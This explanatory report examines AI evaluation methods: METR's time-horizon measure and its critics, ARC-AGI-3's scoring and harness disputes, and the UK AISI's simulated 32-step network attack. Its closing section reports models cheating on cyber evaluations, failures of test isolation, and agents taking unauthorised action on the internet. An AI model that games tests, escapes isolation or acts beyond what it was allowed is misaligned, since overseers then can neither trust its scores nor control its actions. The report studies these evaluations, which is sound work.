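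The new rate is about twice as fast as the seven months in the original paper. It lies between the two recent rates on version 1.1, which were 2.9 months for models released since 2024 and 4.3 months for those released since 2023. So it supports the view that progress sped up after 2023, but it is not evidence of a further acceleration in 2026. From 16 hours in spring 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months would take models to a 167-hour horizon by about spring 2027, over a year before the earliest date in the original forecast. (The 16 hours is a lower bound from a different suite, so this is only a rough projection.)

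METR also gave models tasks that require judgment and that a program can't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America reported that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, whereas METR itself described them as "borderline-useful". Both can be true if a borderline design doesn't count as useful, and on either account the models did much worse than their results on software tasks would suggest. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

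Developers have made much of their recent progress in programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The method works best when a program can check the answer. METR's timed tasks can also be checked this way, because METR needs to score about a thousand runs in a week or two. The time horizon may therefore rise faster than general ability, because it is measured on the kind of task that is easiest to train on.

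Two judgment tasks are too few to establish how large the difference is. METR's verdict on the evaluation designs would be easier to interpret next to its verdict on human designs, since researchers reject many of their own ideas too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would need much more work. The judgment tasks also have no established trend yet, so models could be improving on them just as quickly from a lower starting point. METR can find out only by repeating the tests on later models.

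### Which experts to time

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's results depend on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its staff's peers. The sample is small. The longer tasks in the first suite had 286 successful attempts, an average of three or four per task, and some tasks had none. The sample is also unrepresentative of programmers in general, because many of the baseliners went to leading universities.

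METR replies that it wants to know how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, not a randomly chosen programmer. This choice is reasonable, but it has a large effect on the numbers. Kwa and colleagues compared completion times for real changes to METR's own software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

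The choice of people whose times are used can also affect the trend. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public test built from real software repairs, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the tasks in their own study. The human times in SWE-bench Verified are estimates for engineers who already know the code. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these estimates may be too short mainly for the easier tasks, which would make older models' horizons too low and exaggerate later growth.

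Pay could also distort the times. METR asks people to work quickly, but an hourly wage by itself gives them little reason to. If everyone took 30% longer than necessary, every horizon would be 30% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would change only if people slowed down more on long tasks than on short ones, which is plausible for work that lasts several days.

### Failed attempts

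METR ignores the time people spend on attempts that fail, and almost half the attempts at the longer tasks in the first suite failed. Suppose a third person works on the task from the earlier example for 12 hours and gives up. METR's figure is still 6 hours, because it uses only the two people who succeeded. If the third person would have needed at least 12 hours, the geometric mean for all three is at least 7.6 hours. Leaving out failures therefore tends to make tasks look shorter than they are, which makes models look less capable than they are.

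*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Treating the human times as uncertain widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would matter more, because it would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. A measured horizon of 2 hours could then really be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours.

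ErnestScribbler, the author, is a pseudonymous blogger who used AI to write practically all the code, but the code is public, so anyone can check it. The results agree with Kwa and colleagues' view that the trend is more reliable than the level. They don't rule out the possibility that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short and the newest models' horizons too low, so the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

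### Tidy tasks

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised METR for building its tasks carefully but called using human time to measure difficulty a flawed premise. A task can take a person a long time because it requires hard thinking or because it involves a lot of typing, and the second kind may be easy for a computer. Kwa and colleagues' data partly counter this objection, because human time, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. Human time is therefore a good guide to the difficulty of software tasks in general, but GPT-5's uneven results show that it is a poor guide to single tasks.

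That relationship may not hold for other kinds of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A 12-hour horizon on METR's suite therefore does not imply any particular horizon for law or medicine.

A related objection is that the tasks are too tidy to represent even software work. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences from real work. A program scores each task, so the goal must be precise. The agent doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone else, resources are rarely limited, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues examined the effect by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same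 length, but they had improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

This is fairly good evidence about tasks within METR's suite, but even the messiest had a precise goal and an automatic score. METR has found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. An agent's code can pass every test but lack documentation or be too hard for colleagues to maintain.

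### OpenAI's figures on its own research

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often the company's agents completed real internal research tasks without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

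In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that the time horizon greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Forecasts based on METR's results are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted.

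Naam is right that the levels are far apart, but part of the difference arises because he used forecasts, which extend METR's trend to newer models using their scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by the spring was 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their projects well, this difference in familiarity could account for most of the 15-fold gap. It probably does not account for all of it, because OpenAI's agents in October included newer models than Mythos Preview.

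His conclusion about slow growth depends heavily on the success rate he chose. METR's formula allows a rough check if we treat each range in the table as a single length, 2.8 or 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon then rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each month's estimates use only two data points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, they suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. On METR's suite, the two horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so the gap here may reflect a real difference between METR's tasks and OpenAI's work.

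Unlike METR's tasks, OpenAI's are not fixed, which weakens its figures. Researchers who see agents improve are likely to give them harder or vaguer work, which would hold the success rate down. OpenAI also chose which results to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks or the estimates of human time.

Some evidence suggests that AI speeds up research despite these failures. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated, according to Naam, that the company's index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Readers can't check that judgment because Anthropic required METR to remove the most compelling evidence from the published report. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending explains much of the acceleration. OpenAI's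 figures are compatible with AI speeding up research, since an agent that fails at half of its three-hour tasks can still save a researcher time if checking its work takes only a few minutes.

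## Games scored against human players: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 simple computer games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, released it in March 2026 to measure how efficiently AI models learn something new. The foundation counts the moves people need to win a game and compares a model's count with theirs, whereas METR judges a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. The best model scored 0.37% at release. In September, a newer model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

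### How the games work

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players have at most seven kinds of move: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player moves, so fast reflexes don't help. The foundation tells players which moves are available, but not what the moves do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

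The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, such as a picture of a key or green for "go". The designers assume only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist when they move and that some things pursue goals. To check that the games differ, they asked whether a single program could solve two of them and still be less than half as long as two separate solutions. Software then played each game at random, and the designers aimed for levels that random play would win no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They made some exceptions for the first levels.

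The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It tests commercial models on another 55, called semi-private, and reserves the last 55 for a competition in which entrants must publish their code. The semi-private games could leak because they pass through the developers' servers during a test. NIST avoids this risk in AITE by running the models itself.

The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules. The foundation designed them this way because it believes developers, deliberately or not, had trained their models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling those in its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated numbers into colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. The new design makes this kind of training less useful, but a developer could still generate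 millions of games in the same format, and outsiders can't inspect commercial models' training data to check whether one has.

### The human players

The foundation had collected results from online players during a trial in 2025, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* explains that some of them might have played before without logging in. The foundation therefore based its baseline on members of the public whom it tested in person at a centre in San Francisco, without telling them that the study concerned AI. Chollet wrote on the forum Hacker News that many of them were unemployed or underemployed. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they completed. Each person had one attempt at a game, and staff asked players to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

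In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. If each person attended one session, the fees came to between $56,000 and $68,000, and the bonuses added at most $14,500. The foundation also had to pay for the testing centre and the in-house studio that made the games. It accepts tax-deductible donations, but its paper does not name its funders or give the total cost of the test.

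The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed every level. However, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players succeeded in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten players completed the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 completed the hardest. The success rate on the private games was probably lower, since they are harder.

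The rule of two successes also lets some very hard games through. If only one person in ten could solve a game, a group of ten would still have a 26% chance of including at least two people who solved it. The foundation sent failed games back to their designers for revision and retesting, which gave the games further chances to pass.

### How human moves enter the score

For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of moves they used and takes the median as the human baseline. With an even number of people, it takes the higher of the two middle values. If *h* is the baseline and *a* is the number of moves the model used, then:

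level score = (*h* / *a*)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores (1/2)², or 25%, on that level. One that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises models that try moves blindly until something works. A level the model doesn't complete scores zero, and one it completes in fewer moves than the baseline can score up to 115%. (The formula printed in the paper applies this cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and the scoring rules from ARC Prize both give 115%.)

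The game score is an average in which later levels count for more:

game score = (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

Here *S*₁ is the score on level 1, and *n* is the number of levels. A model that completes all five levels of a game with twice the baseline number of moves scores 25%. If it completes only the first three, it scores 25% × 6/15, or 10%. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 40% for three levels out of five. The final score is the average of all the game scores.

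The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, because testing one model on the whole set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The effect on scores was not negligible compared with the scores at release, although the foundation calls it negligible because a level completed at the limit would earn only 4%. A model that needed six times the baseline number of moves to solve each level would score zero with the limit and 2.8% without it, which was several times the best score at the time.

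momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", or choosing an analysis to get the desired result. The two figures do measure different things. The 100% is the share of games that at least two people completed, while the model's score is an average that falls with every failure and every wasted move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. That is less than half of what the slogan suggests, but still far above what any leading model could do in March, so the accusation goes too far. The gap was real, and the foundation published its scoring rule along with the human results for the public games.

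### The April change and the scores up to July

At release, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's result, and no level could score more than 100%. The foundation changed both rules on 14 April, after nearly a million plays of the public games. It had found at least one level where an unlucky early choice made the best result impossible, so the second-best player's result partly reflected luck. It had also found that the 100% cap prevented a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one from scoring 100% for the game.

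Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 moves, and a model takes 60. Under the old rule the baseline was 24 moves and the model scored 16%. Under the new one the baseline is 30 and the model scores 25%.

The best score rose from 0.37% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6). According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Opus had scored 0.25% in March, behind Gemini and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, even though the new rules can only raise a score, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the rounding. Differences this small are a poor basis for ranking models.

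The table shows successive records on the semi-private games, with both of GPT-6 Astra's results.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Standard | 0.37% (old scoring) |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
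| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Even the results from the standard harness are not fully comparable. In June the foundation rewrote its prompt to invite models to keep notes for later turns. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation did not retest the six earlier models because this would have cost about $40,000. Some of the later improvement could therefore be due to the prompt. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says that the foundation also tested Opus 5 at only one of its reasoning settings because there was little time before the release.

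### Why the harness mattered

The foundation had decided before release to test every model with the same prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure the model rather than the skill of whoever built the software around it (the harness). An early experiment supported this policy. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The harness contained strategies that suited only some games.

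In July OpenAI pointed out a different problem. Its models reason privately before each reply, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most 42 past screens, though some games take hundreds of moves.

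OpenAI reran the public games with two general settings that it also uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its leaderboard score. But the settings contained no knowledge of the games, so OpenAI's objection to that score is much stronger than a complaint that the foundation had banned a program designed to play them.

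The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The two scores come from different harnesses and different sets of games, and Opus 5's score is from the harder semi-private set. The article also reports that Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. But he ruled out harnesses made for the test, and acknowledged that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue".

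### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the foundation tested it with both harnesses. The *Standard* harness keeps only the notes that the model writes in its replies. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

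| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

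Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every setting. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking in its replies, which the Standard harness keeps. The difference could also be due to chance if each figure comes from a single run.

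The foundation treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives models from all developers the same minimal interface. It also argues that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, immediately made the mistake the foundation wants to prevent by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is between Astra's Standard result of 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

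This second argument is weaker. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and nobody regards this as outside help. A model that has learned to rely on its stored reasoning loses a comparable memory when the harness deletes that reasoning. The adapter is therefore fairer for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness is still better for comparing it with models tested earlier, though imperfect, because the same interface can handicap one developer's models more than another's.

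A test designer who leaves the harness open can't tell whether a higher score is due to the model or the software. But fixing the harness in advance requires guessing how future models will work, and the foundation guessed wrong about memory. A more durable approach would be to fix the rules for harnesses instead of the software: the same information about the game, no strategies written for it, no outside tools, and general features only if every customer can use them. Chollet's reply to OpenAI comes close to this. The designer would still need to run a common harness alongside, as the foundation now does, and that is expensive. The twelve runs in the table cost about $359,000 in total, more than four times the highest estimate above for payments to all the human testers.

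### What Astra's result means

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has learned a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to need many more moves than people even after they learned to win.

The human baseline was not demanding, however. Testers earned $5 for completing a game and nothing extra for using few moves, and the session's time limit gave them a reason to play quickly. Models can reason at length between moves without losing points. People paid to save moves, with no time limit, might have finished in fewer, which would have made the baseline harder to match. Moves are also only one measure of efficiency. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while a human tester cost $12.78 per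 attempted game before bonuses.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra included a statement from Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, that the model had effectively reached human parity on the test. The foundation calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside the test.

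Models from three developers have since scored close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October and, in November, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The list has no column for the harness, so these figures may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the leading models, but it may still be useful for smaller ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%.

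The foundation has not announced a successor to ARC-AGI-3. It is considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and whether they can innovate without a set goal. Human baselines for either ability would be much harder to obtain than move counts from a 90-minute session.

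## Tests governments prepare before a release: the UK's simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. It tests some models before release, when there is too little time to design a test from scratch. AISI therefore builds its tests in advance and runs them on earlier models, so it can compare a new model's scores with the earlier models' scores right away. One of these tests, The Last Ones (TLO), simulates a 32-step attack on a company's computer network.

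### Access to unreleased models

AISI started work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. It has a budget of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing power. According to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, the government's 2025 spending review promised the institute £240 million, which would last a little over three and a half years at that rate. The money pays for research on many kinds of risk, so the cost of a single test can't be worked out from these figures. Public funding makes AISI less dependent on developers than Epoch was on OpenAI when Epoch built FrontierMath. But AISI still needs developers to provide their models early, and its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary.

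In April 2024 the UK's AISI and its US counterpart agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. AISI published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models.

The US institute is now CAISI, the NIST centre whose pre-release tests are separate from AITE. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased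 advanced models. The agreements allow tests in classified environments, and specialists from other parts of government can take part.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced safeguards or none, because a model that refuses to attack a computer would score zero even if it were capable of doing so. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, places this kind of test after the developer has trained the model to follow instructions but before it adds safeguards. The results help the developer decide how strong the safeguards need to be. Testers then repeat the test with the safeguards in place to check whether they work.

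### How long testers get

In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described tight deadlines before a release as a key challenge. AISI therefore started with quick tests and went further only if the results were concerning or surprising. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If the results suggest that a dangerous ability has increased, testers spend another week or two looking for better prompts, developing new attacks on the safeguards and examining individual successes and failures. The most thorough tests take several weeks and can include experiments with human participants. Testing a model at all three levels would take a month or more.

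Outside evaluators typically have limited time, limited access to the model and limited technical information about it. As a result, they may miss a dangerous ability or overestimate a harmless one. The EU's Code of Practice calls for them to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice, and NIST's announcement of the US agreements mentions no minimum period.

With tests ready, results can appear quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI, which had tested the model before its release, published its findings within two weeks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) came out on 23 July. The timing mattered because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards.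 However, the two institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

### Scores kept from earlier models

AISI periodically runs its automated tests on publicly available models, partly to create a baseline for later ones. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on models released from 2022 to October 2025. Some tests also have human baselines, set by experts or non-experts depending on who might misuse the model. Unlike MLCommons, which converts AILuminate scores into grades, AISI publishes the models' scores side by side.

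AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of the institute's 96 short cyber tasks, chosen to allow comparisons with older models. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight are for experts with at least ten years' experience.

For these comparisons AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The limit makes scores comparable over time but understates what newer models can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within the limit, and always solved the sixth without it. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons. In July 2026 AISI warned that testers should interpret any estimate of cyber risk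 in light of the computing budget used to produce it. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

CAISI combines test results on one scale, so it can compare models that have taken different sets of tests. A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower model has an even chance, the higher one has a 91% chance. Kimi K3's score is based on a single public test with 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wider than those of the other models.

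AISI and CAISI belong to NAAIMES, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its July 2026 practice document, NAAIMES asks evaluators who are designing a test procedure to consider whether the results will be comparable, whether the conditions resemble real use, and what the test will cost. It leaves open whether versions of a test that use less computing are good practice. The document is mainly for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It excludes tests of agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, because these raise further questions about the software around the model and how to isolate it. For such tests, NAAIMES refers readers to NIST's draft guidance and METR's protocol, although it says that many of its own recommendations also apply to agents. TLO, which AISI and CAISI have run together, is a test of agents, so the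 NAAIMES guidance does not fully cover it.

### How The Last Ones works

AISI's earlier cyber tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, each of which tests a single skill by having a model find a hidden piece of text on a target computer. In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that such challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI systems, and that the institute was starting to build its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview 14 months later. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI with the ranges, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes the institute thanking it for its expertise in designing and building them.

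TLO simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and tries to take it over completely, without human help. A full takeover takes 32 steps, and AISI counts how many the model completes before it finishes or uses 100 million tokens. AISI usually runs each model ten times, then reports the average number of steps completed and how many runs reached the end.

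Counting steps gives partial credit, which is useful while no model can finish. The share of completed runs is a stricter measure, because a single obstacle can stop a run. If a model had the same chance of getting past every step, it would need a 96.3% chance at each one to finish 30% of its runs, and 98.4% to finish 60%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore double the completion rate. (In reality some steps are harder than others, and models tend to stall at particular points.)

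AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. It has not measured this time, though it has timed experts on over a third of its short cyber tasks. The estimate could be well off because the hours depend heavily on which experts do the work, as METR's timings showed. Comparisons between models on TLO don't depend on the estimate.

### Results

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete TLO. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps. The following month AISI published results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table also includes two Chinese models that AISI tested later. It gives a 95% interval for each model's long-run completion rate.

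| Published (2026) | Model | Average steps | Runs completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| July | GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| July | Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

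By July, four closed models had completed TLO. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the most capable ones completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* names GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 as the models that nearly completed the full simulation in AISI's tests.

The earlier scores let AISI measure the gap between two models in months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, averaged 11 of the 32 steps. That was about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had got, so on this test GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. On the short tasks it matched models released only four months before it. AISI had earlier found gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

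Kimi K3 averaged one step more than Claude Opus 4.6, but one of its ten runs completed the attack by reaching step 32. The other nine must have averaged about 15 steps, slightly fewer than Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 would therefore seem more dangerous to someone worried about a single successful attack, even though the two models' typical performance was similar.

### What ten runs can establish

The intervals in the table are wide because ten runs are a small sample. If a model completes *x* of *n* runs, the interval contains every true completion rate *p* for which:

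(*x*/*n* − *p*)² ≤ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

Completing 3 of 10 runs is consistent with underlying completion rates from 11% to 60%. A model that completed 30 of 100 runs would have the same average but a much narrower interval, from 22% to 40%.

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed six runs and the earlier version three, out of twenty in total. AISI describes the newer version's result as stronger. The newer version may well be a better model, but these runs are weak evidence for that. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 37% of the time. Further evidence of improvement comes from AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version had never completed.

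AISI would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%. A run cost roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 42 runs would cost about $3,600, compared with $850 for ten. Newer models may be more expensive, but at these prices the extra runs would cost little compared with the staff time that went into the test.

The average number of steps uses more information, but it is also uncertain. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three runs, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 for the overall average to be 22. That difference implies a standard deviation of at least 7 steps and a 95% interval of at least 5 steps either way. Opus 4.6's average has its own margin of error, so the 6-step gap between the two models may not be reliable by itself. Kimi K3's 11.5-step gap from the leading US models is much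 more convincing.

Running a model on TLO more times would reduce the uncertainty about its performance there, but not about its performance on other networks. NIST makes the same distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. AISI had only two ranges in May 2026, and in July it treated comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on the short tasks because it had so few ranges.

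### What the simulation leaves out

TLO has no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. Its designers also deliberately included an attack route, whereas a real attacker can't be sure that one exists. AISI therefore concludes only that models that complete TLO can attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended networks once someone has given them access. Ghanem had criticized the older challenges for representing defensive monitoring poorly, so TLO fixed only part of the problem he described.

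AISI also can't tell from a low step count whether a model stopped because it lacked a security skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Cooling Tower concerns industrial equipment, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack the equipment.

The token limit also affects the scores. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have done better with more. In the April comparison, AISI gave some older models fewer long runs. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens, but only five of up to 100 million. AISI made no special effort to find the best prompts and tools for the open models in its July comparison, so it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

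### What the preparation cost

AISI has said that its evaluation suites took thousands of hours to build in total, but it hasn't given a separate figure for TLO in its accounts of the results. Because TLO was ready in advance, AISI could test Mythos Preview on a task that no model had completed and compare it with several earlier models within two weeks of the model's announcement. Testers who started only when they received the model could have used public challenges, but those wouldn't have tested the ability to combine many steps into one attack. The comparison with earlier models was also more useful than the 20-hour estimate, because AISI had measured those models under similar conditions.

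Work on a test continues after it is finished. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so staff have to check how a model got its result before they count it. Isolation failed in several developers' tests in 2026. Agents in one of AISI's own tests also took unauthorised action on the internet, although AISI had deliberately given them internet access, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI is now adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a working solution. Models may score lower under the tighter controls without being less capable. AISI could measure this effect by running an older model under the old and new conditions, as METR did when it changed its harness.

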